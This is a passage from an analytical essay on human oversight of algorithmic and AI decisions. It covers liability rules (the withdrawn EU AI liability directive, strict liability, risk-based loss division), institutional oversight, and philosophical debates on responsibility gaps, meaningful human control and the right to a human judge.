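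The proposal might not have helped the man sent home from the clinic. The think tank cep notes that the proposal didn't apply where an AI system had merely provided information for a decision. A deployer could have argued that the doctor's assessment caused the harm, even if she had only glanced at the rating. Frattone thinks courts could have closed this gap by drawing on *SCHUFA* to find that a decision shaped substantially by a score isn't a purely human assessment. But until they did, the proposal would have given companies another reason to add a nominal reviewer.

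The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. It formally withdrew it in October, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a history of the proposal. Frattone argues that victims lost more from the withdrawal than businesses did, because companies would have needed advice on each country's liability law even if the proposal had passed.

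The argument resumed in Parliament in October 2026, when lawmakers called for the directive's return and the Commission defended the withdrawal (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the Green member Kim van Sparrentak, who compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone would hold the manufacturer liable. The comparison is a stronger argument for new liability rules on financial losses than on injuries, because the new product rules already treat software much like a charger when someone gets hurt. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. This answers the complaint that AI is unregulated, but the Act's fines don't compensate anyone.

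### Paying without judging the reviewer

Lawmakers could also make the deployer strictly liable, so the patient would not need to show what the doctor could have done in 15 seconds. The European Parliament called for this in 2020 for operators of high-risk AI. British law already does something similar for self-driving cars by making the insurer pay first.

In the clinic example, strict liability should produce the same level of care as a well-applied Hand test. A clinic that pays for every error would buy the first check but not the second, because one check gives it the lowest total cost. Patients bear the remaining $800,000 in losses under negligence law, because the clinic took reasonable care, while under strict liability the clinic bears them and presumably passes the cost on in its prices. Strict liability also gives the clinic a reason to take precautions that a court wouldn't think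 to ask about.

The main objection to strict liability for algorithmic systems is that it could slow the adoption of systems that make fewer mistakes. Suppose doctors working without software get 7 per cent of 10,000 decisions wrong, one error in five is careless, and each error costs $2,000 in compensation. Under negligence law, the clinic pays only for the 140 careless errors, or $280,000. If it uses software with a human check, only 4 per cent of decisions are wrong, but strict liability makes it pay for all 400 errors, or $800,000, plus the cost of the check. The clinic would save money by keeping the method that produces more errors. Legislators could avoid this by applying the same liability rule to both methods, as Germany does for cars.

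Htin also objects that strict liability might burden open-source developers with every misuse of their work, and that it suits products that stay the same better than AI systems that change after sale. The revised directive partly addresses these objections by exempting non-commercial open-source software and keeping manufacturers liable for defects that arise through updates they control. Frattone worries more about deployers, and considers strict liability potentially disproportionate for users without technical expertise. A small clinic could insure itself, but might not be able to afford the premium.

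Doctors might also take less care if the clinic always pays. This concern is fair but limited, because an employer that pays for mistakes has a strong reason to train and discipline its staff. French law already largely protects employees from victims' claims. The threat of a lawsuit also does little to improve a doctor's work when the doctor can't see the error.

Under strict liability, a claimant must still prove that the decision was wrong and caused a loss, which may be hard for a loan applicant who can't show that she would have repaid. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat in the United States proposed a less sweeping change in October 2026, a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

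### Dividing the loss by risk

If a court can't tell whether the software or the review was to blame, it might divide the loss according to how much each party added to the risk. The British precedent concerns mesothelioma, a cancer usually caused by breathing asbestos. Many victims had been exposed by several employers, and doctors couldn't tell which exposure had caused the disease. The House of Lords ruled in 2002 that such a victim could claim from any employer that had wrongfully increased the risk. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), it limited each employer's liability to its share of that risk, based mainly on how long and how heavily it had exposed the worker.

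Many former employers no longer existed and had no traceable insurer, so victims lost those employers' shares of the compensation. Parliament reversed the rule for mesothelioma less than three months after the ruling. Under the Compensation Act 2006, a victim can recover the full amount from any responsible employer, which can then seek contributions from the others. Under the *Barker* rule, a patient suing over an AI-assisted decision would face the same problem if the start-up that supplied the software had gone bankrupt.

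Liability is also hard to divide mathematically, because failures of software and review multiply, whereas asbestos exposures roughly add up. Suppose good software would be wrong in 2 per cent of cases and a properly organised review would catch 80 per cent of the errors, leaving 0.4 per cent of patients with an uncorrected error. If the actual software is wrong in 5 per cent of cases and the clinic's hurried review catches 40 per cent of the errors, the figure rises to 3 per cent, an increase of 2.6 percentage points. Bad software with a good review would have added 0.6 points, and good software with a bad review 0.8. The other 1.2 points arise only because both failed. A court could split those points equally between the two failures, but an equal split doesn't follow from the arithmetic.

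### Making the agency justify the system first

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveys oversight policies and concludes that they make flawed systems look acceptable and let agencies and vendors shift blame onto junior staff. He would replace this reliance on individual reviewers with a two-stage process he calls institutional oversight, which would intervene before anyone is harmed.

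First, the agency must justify the system in writing. It has to consider how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given what is at stake:

| | Little need for individual judgement | Great need for individual judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy algorithm | Rely mainly on the algorithm | People decide, unless tests show that the algorithm helps them |
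| Untrustworthy algorithm | People decide, unless tests show that the algorithm helps them | People decide alone |

If the agency wants people and software to work together, it must show that people can oversee the system and that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests running laboratory experiments first with members of the public, which is quick and cheap, and then with the professionals who would use the system. The agency would also need a plan to monitor the system after launch, including checks on whether staff override it more often for one racial group than another.

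Second, the public or an elected body must approve the agency's case before the agency can use the system. Green's model is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology. State and federal agencies could instead publish their plans and respond to comments, as American agencies do with new regulations.

Green's proposal puts the burden of proof on the agency that chose the system, which must show that oversight works before anyone can rely on it. Michigan would have had to test MIDAS, and whether staff could correct its errors, before accusing anyone of fraud. Staff could still be held accountable, but Green would judge them less harshly if the agency should never have used the algorithm or could not reasonably have expected them to oversee it.

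The tests would cost money, and small agencies might struggle to pay for them. Approval also takes time, and the delay does harm if the existing process is worse. If software with a check lowered the error rate from 7 to 4 per cent, a year's delay would mean 300 more errors for every 10,000 decisions. An elected council may also not be good at judging experiments, and could approve a popular system on weak evidence.

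Approval also does not compensate anyone, so institutional oversight would have to work alongside liability. Such oversight could still help an injured person in court, because before relying on its reviewers, the agency would have had to record what it knew about their ability to catch errors.

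## Whether a person in the loop is morally responsible

Whoever pays for a harm, a person usually deserves blame for it only if she had enough control over what happened and knew enough about what she was doing. In *The responsibility gap*, the philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004) specifies that she must know the facts surrounding her action, be able to decide freely, and have suitable alternatives to choose from.

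Suppose a bank employee confirms a loan refusal because the applicant's score is low. She can't see the factors behind the score, which is low only because the credit agency's data contain a mistake. She has some control, since she could have granted the loan. But nothing on her screen reveals the mistake, so she isn't to blame for missing it.

It would be different if the file contained a letter about the mistake and she never opened it. Ignorance excuses a person only if she isn't to blame for it. As with legal fault, much depends on whether her employer gave her time to read the file. Even if she had no time, she may be responsible for something smaller, such as recording that she had reviewed a file when she hadn't.

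People's sense of their own responsibility seems to depend on the same two conditions. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people monitored a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, the screen listed six possible actions, and an AI system left six, four, two or one of them available, disabling any others as unsafe. Participants could also reject every action. In the last emergency, all the actions led to a crash.

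Participants with only one action felt less responsible than the others, and felt they knew less and had contributed less to the crash. They didn't hold the developer more responsible in turn. Having two options rather than six made no significant difference. Only the group with a single option made significantly better decisions, so restricting options improved safety only when it also removed the choice that made people feel responsible.

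Participants rejected every action in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions. Faas and colleagues suggest that this option was a "pseudo-choice", because doing nothing couldn't save the drone. A bank employee who can block a refusal letter but can't grant the loan is in a similar position.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias starts with ordinary products. Someone who burns her house down with a candle is responsible because she knew how candles behave, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. A machine that learns while in use fits neither case. One of his examples is a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted what the lifts would learn.

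His argument can be set out in five steps:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it and predict its behaviour well enough.
2. The makers and operators of a machine that learns in use can't predict or control what it will do in a particular case.
3. Human supervision often can't restore that control, because the machine has information the supervisor lacks or acts too fast for her.
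4. Society won't give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work.
5. There will therefore be more and more harms for which nobody is responsible.

The third premise is about reviewers. In a footnote on software that diagnoses lung cancer, Matthias considers having a human expert check every diagnosis and take responsibility for it. He dismisses the idea too quickly, arguing that the software is meant for places without an expert and that nobody would need the machine if every machine could have one. Hospitals and banks now use similar software alongside qualified staff, and the law often requires them to. But a modified version of the premise still holds, since a reviewer can be present and still know less than the software or have too little time.

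The second premise covers fewer systems than it may seem. A bank can test a scoring model that stays the same between updates and learn how often it is wrong. Matthias correctly objects that statistics can't guarantee against a particular error, but people can be responsible for taking a risk without knowing who will be hurt. A clinic that knows its software misses one heart attack in fifty is responsible for relying on it, even though the clinic can't tell which patient the software will miss.

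The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies similar reasoning to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, and argues roughly as follows:

1. It is wrong to use a weapon if nobody can typically be held responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers aren't responsible unless they were negligent, because the weapon makes choices that they could neither predict nor control.
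3. The commander isn't responsible, because the order to attack didn't determine which targets the weapon chose.
4. The machine isn't responsible, because it can't suffer and so nobody can punish it.
5. Using such weapons is therefore wrong.

Sparrow accepts that a commander is responsible for artillery shells that miss, so his argument applies only to weapons that are more than unpredictable. He compares such a weapon to a child soldier, who is too independent for the commander to control but too immature to be responsible himself. Matthias thinks society can't give up learning machines, whereas Sparrow concludes that armies shouldn't use such weapons.

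He also considers requiring a human to approve each attack. He thinks this would solve the problem for a while, but that faster combat and the risk of jammed communications would push armies to remove the human. He also doubts how much the human would really decide. A fighter pilot may have to rely on icons that mark other aircraft as friendly or hostile, based on a computer's interpretation of radar data. If an icon is wrong, the pilot has still decided to fire, but the computer had already made the judgement that mattered. The same problem arises well beyond war. A loan officer who sees only a score has more time than the pilot but depends on the software in the same way.

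### Replies to the argument

Many critics look for responsibility in the decision to use the machine. Johannes Himmelreich argues that commanders can control whether autonomous weapons cause harm, which contradicts Sparrow's premise that the commander isn't responsible and Matthias's premise that operators lack control. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, similarly argue that a manager can't plead ignorance of what a car would do if she put it on the road knowing that nobody could predict its behaviour well enough. They are less sure about the developers, who have less say in such decisions. Even Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts that learn without advertising their dangers.

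This reply works when the decision to deploy was careless. But suppose a hospital tests a system thoroughly, finds that it makes half as many mistakes as the doctors, and trains its staff to use it. A patient then dies because of one of the system's mistakes. The hospital is responsible for choosing the system, but the choice was a good one, so perhaps nobody deserves blame for the death. The gap is therefore smaller than Matthias suggests, but it still exists.

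Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap. People hold each other responsible in several ways, such as asking for reasons or expecting someone to put things right, and they can still do so when nobody deserves blame. This challenges Matthias's first premise, which treats the conditions for blame as the conditions for every kind of responsibility.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, reject the same premise in another way. They propose a "blank check", under which a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Volvo's promise to accept liability for its cars in autonomous mode was a commercial version of this. Such a promise can oblige someone to pay, apologise or resign, but it is harder to see how it could make an innocent volunteer guilty.

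Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's main objection is to Matthias's conclusion, which treats as one gap what they think are at least four.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Nobody at the bank or the agency could have foreseen a wrong refusal |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their decisions to one another | A loan officer can't tell an applicant why the score was low |
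| Public accountability | Public bodies that can explain their decisions to citizens | A benefits agency leaves the choice of factors to a private contractor |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to fulfil it | Managers look only at how much time the software saves |

They also say that machine learning isn't the only source of these gaps. Large organisations have always been able to spread a decision over so many people that no one is to blame for it. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. A measure that closes one gap may leave the others open. Strict liability can get a victim paid without giving her an explanation, and software that explains its scores doesn't make managers care about wrong refusals.

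Others accept that responsibility gaps exist but deny that they are always bad, which challenges Sparrow's first premise. Simpson and Müller, whose argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, point out that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable care, and that society tolerates this. Simpson and Müller would tolerate the same from machines if the risk to each person were as low as technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable, but they object that nobody has yet settled what reasonable care means for AI, and that letting engineers set the threshold would give experts too much power.

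John Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. A doctor who has to choose which of two patients gets the last intensive-care bed may feel guilty whatever she decides, and letting a machine choose could spare her that. However, someone still has to decide which criteria the machine uses, so much of the choice may only have moved from the doctor to a committee. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues both that autonomous systems need not create a gap and that having one is not necessarily a problem.

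Danaher has also warned that people who want someone to punish may look for a scapegoat. The reviewer is usually the nearest candidate, so even if a responsibility gap is acceptable in theory, in practice she may become the "moral crumple zone", blamed for an outcome she had little control over.

### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) propose designing systems differently to prevent gaps in responsibility. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where many governments and campaigners supported the principle without a detailed account of what it meant. Being in the loop isn't enough for meaningful control, because the person's job might be to press a button by reflex whenever a light comes on.

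Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base their account on a theory of ordinary actions by the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this theory, someone is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. An agoraphobic who sees an injured stranger in the street may recognise a strong reason to help and still be unable to go outside, so the process behind his staying indoors doesn't respond to reasons well enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory to processes that include machines and several people, and arrive at two conditions.

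The tracking condition requires the whole system, people and software together, to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and facts, so that it would behave differently if they were different. For example, one image classifier told wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. It gave the right answers, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A credit score could likewise be accurate on average while relying on something that has no bearing on whether a particular person can repay.

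The tracing condition requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one person who designed or used the system. That person must understand what the system can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects, but she need not have been in control at the time. A drunk driver, for example, may be incapable of driving safely, but he is responsible for a crash because he chose to drink knowing that he would drive.

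A person who takes a job in the loop therefore also has a duty to check whether the system will let her do what she ought to do. A pilot should check her cockpit in this way, although she has to rely on engineers and inspectors for much of the checking. Designers must make such checks possible.

Both conditions can be applied to a woman whose credit score is low because she was out of work last year. She has since found a permanent job, and the bank's policy is to lend to anyone who can afford to repay.

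| | Rubber-stamping reviewer | Well-placed reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| What she does | Sees the score and confirms the refusal within seconds | Reads the file, notices the new job, checks it and grants the loan |
| Tracking | Fails, because the new job makes no difference to the decision | Met in this case, because the decision changes with the facts |
| Tracing | Probably leads past her to the managers who designed the review, if they understood the system | Leads to her for this decision, and to the managers for the system |

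Tracking is a feature of the whole system, so a system can still have it when the reviewer rubber-stamps decisions. If the software already took new jobs into account, the bank might meet the condition with or without her. To test whether she contributes anything, the bank could give her pairs of files with the same score and one important difference. If her decisions never differ within a pair, she adds nothing to tracking.

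Responsibility could still be traced to the rubber-stamping reviewer, as it is to the drunk driver, if she had plenty of time and got into the habit of not reading. But however many people had signed the refusal, it could not be traced to a suitable person if nobody at the bank or the agency understood what the score could and couldn't do.

The account is less definite about whose reasons count. They may be a designer's, a manager's or a legislator's, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system under meaningful human control can pursue bad goals. For example, a bank might want to avoid lending in poor districts and have software that reliably does so. Critics could reply that the bank's reasons aren't the relevant moral ones, but then they have to settle what the bank ought to do before applying the test.

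### Power, understanding, self-control and intentions

The conditions proposed by Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, concern the individual overseer rather than the whole system. They hold that she is effective if and only if she has all four of these:

- Causal power. She can make a real difference to the system or its effects, which a broken stop button would not let her do.
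- Epistemic access. She knows enough about the system, the risk and the available interventions, though her knowledge need not be perfect.
- Self-control. She can decide on any of the available actions and carry it out, which includes being able to keep paying attention.
- Fitting intentions. She wants to reduce the risk.

Power, knowledge and self-control are enough to make a person in the loop morally responsible, but to be effective she also needs fitting intentions. A prejudiced loan officer who has the first three but prefers to leave unfair refusals alone is fully responsible for them, though ineffective. A conscientious colleague who sees only the score has fitting intentions but lacks knowledge, so she is neither effective nor responsible for the errors she cannot detect from it.

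Self-control is the condition that employers most easily overlook. Sterz and colleagues describe someone who oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person can't help letting her mind wander. Rafaela Vasquez would have had a good excuse in Tempe if her mind had only wandered. But she chose to look at a phone, which Uber's rules prohibited. Her responsibility can be traced to that choice, even if she was too absorbed to react by the time Elaine Herzberg appeared. Uber shares the responsibility because it left her to do the job alone.

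An overseer's intentions are harder to design for. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) says designers may not be able to stop people with bad intentions from overseeing badly, but suggests that motivating and satisfying work makes good intentions more likely.

The word "effective" is slightly misleading, because a person who meets the four conditions is only in a position to reduce risk. The experiments on reviewers suggest that she may still miss many errors.

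### Does deeper involvement blur responsibility?

Chiodo and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a reviewer who interacts more with the software can improve its decisions but makes it harder to tell who caused them. The improvement is uncertain because her mistakes can accumulate. If a good decision requires ten correct answers and she gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, she will get all ten right only about 60 per cent of the time. Asking her more questions helps only if her answers are good enough or the software can recover from a bad one.

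The claimed drawback depends on a weak step in the argument, where Chiodo and colleagues equate predicting what will happen with explaining what has happened. Asking the human more questions gives the calculation more possible paths, which makes its result harder to predict. Twenty yes-or-no questions allow more than a million paths, but once the calculation is over, only one has occurred, and the list of answers identifies it. In their formalism, everything except the human's answers is deterministic, so anyone with the program, the original data and the answers could replay every step. If the software uses random numbers, the organisation would have to record those too.

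Suppose a loan applicant scores 580 and needs 600. The reviewer suggests counting rent payments, the software adds 30 points for them, and the bank makes a loan that the applicant can't repay. An investigator later finds that the software should have added only 15 points. She reruns the calculation and gets 580 without the suggestion, and 595 with the suggestion and the correct weight. The bank would have refused the loan at either score, so the suggestion and the faulty weight were both necessary for the bad loan.

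The records contain the full calculation, but they don't determine how to divide the blame. That is a moral or legal question, and in this case it isn't very difficult. Counting rent was reasonable, but the weight it was given was a mistake.

Chiodo and colleagues' doubts about logs are more justified when a different answer would have led to different questions. Without the suggestion about rent, the software might have asked the reviewer about savings, and no log records her answer to a question she was never asked. The investigator could ask her now, but knowing how the loan turned out may influence her answer.

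This uncertainty arises because real people don't always give the same answer to the same question, although the formalism treats the human as a fixed function that does. Courts deal with similar uncertainty when they ask whether a patient would have refused an operation if the surgeon had warned her of the risks. Records of each step, including the reviewer's reasons at the time, would therefore remove most of the trade-off, unless the software was a language model that its provider has since changed or withdrawn.

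### Whether some decisions are owed a human judge

Besides preventing harm or answering for it, a human may be needed for the sake of dignity. On this argument, some decisions should come from a human even if a machine would make them more accurately. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *The Human Control Over Autonomous Robotic Systems*, explain that the argument is used against autonomous weapons because a person under attack from a machine can't appeal to the humanity she shares with whoever is on the other side. They extend it to courts, where they think genuine moral agents should be the ultimate source of decisions about people's freedom, welfare and property. They suggest this could amount to a right of access to human justice, although they would still let software do some of the work.

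Sparrow's early paper said that enemies are owed at least someone who accepts responsibility for killing them, and that denying them this treats them like vermin. In *Robots and respect* (2016), Sparrow returned to the idea that autonomous weapons fail to show respect for the people they target. A reply, also titled *Robots and Respect* (2016), calls the supposed difference from accepted weapons illusory. Artillery crews, after all, also kill people they never see. This comparison does more damage to the case for human loan officers, who may never meet the applicant, than to the case for human judges, whom defendants can usually address.

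The main objection to requiring human judges is that they might make more mistakes than software. If human judges were wrong in 6 per cent of cases and software in 4 per cent, requiring humans would mean 200 more wrong decisions in every 10,000. An innocent person who goes to prison because of a judge's error could reasonably say that this, too, shows little respect for her. Software might also treat similar cases more consistently. Defenders of human judgment can reply that people are owed more than accuracy. Most people would want a defendant to have a hearing even if the evidence left no doubt about the verdict.

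Amoroso and Tamburrini are also concerned about consequences, because software trained on past decisions could stop the law from developing as society's views change. They expected it to be a long time before machines could revise their own rules in this way. Language models can now produce arguments for departing from a precedent, so the concern is more convincing if it is about authority. Even if a program could identify when the law ought to change, it isn't obvious that the program should have the authority to change it.

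Some of what dignity requires may not need a human. In 2019 Italy's Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, accepted that public bodies could automate standard procedures, but required them to justify the results in terms that citizens and judges can understand. A clear explanation from a machine might show an applicant more respect than an unexplained refusal signed by an official. If dignity requires that another person listen to the applicant, a reviewer who spends 40 seconds on a file doesn't meet that requirement either.

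The argument is also unclear about who holds the right to a human judge. If the state owes one to the defendant, the defendant should presumably be able to decline it and choose the more accurate machine. Defenders of the argument could justify refusing that choice only by showing that the public also has an interest in humans judging one another.
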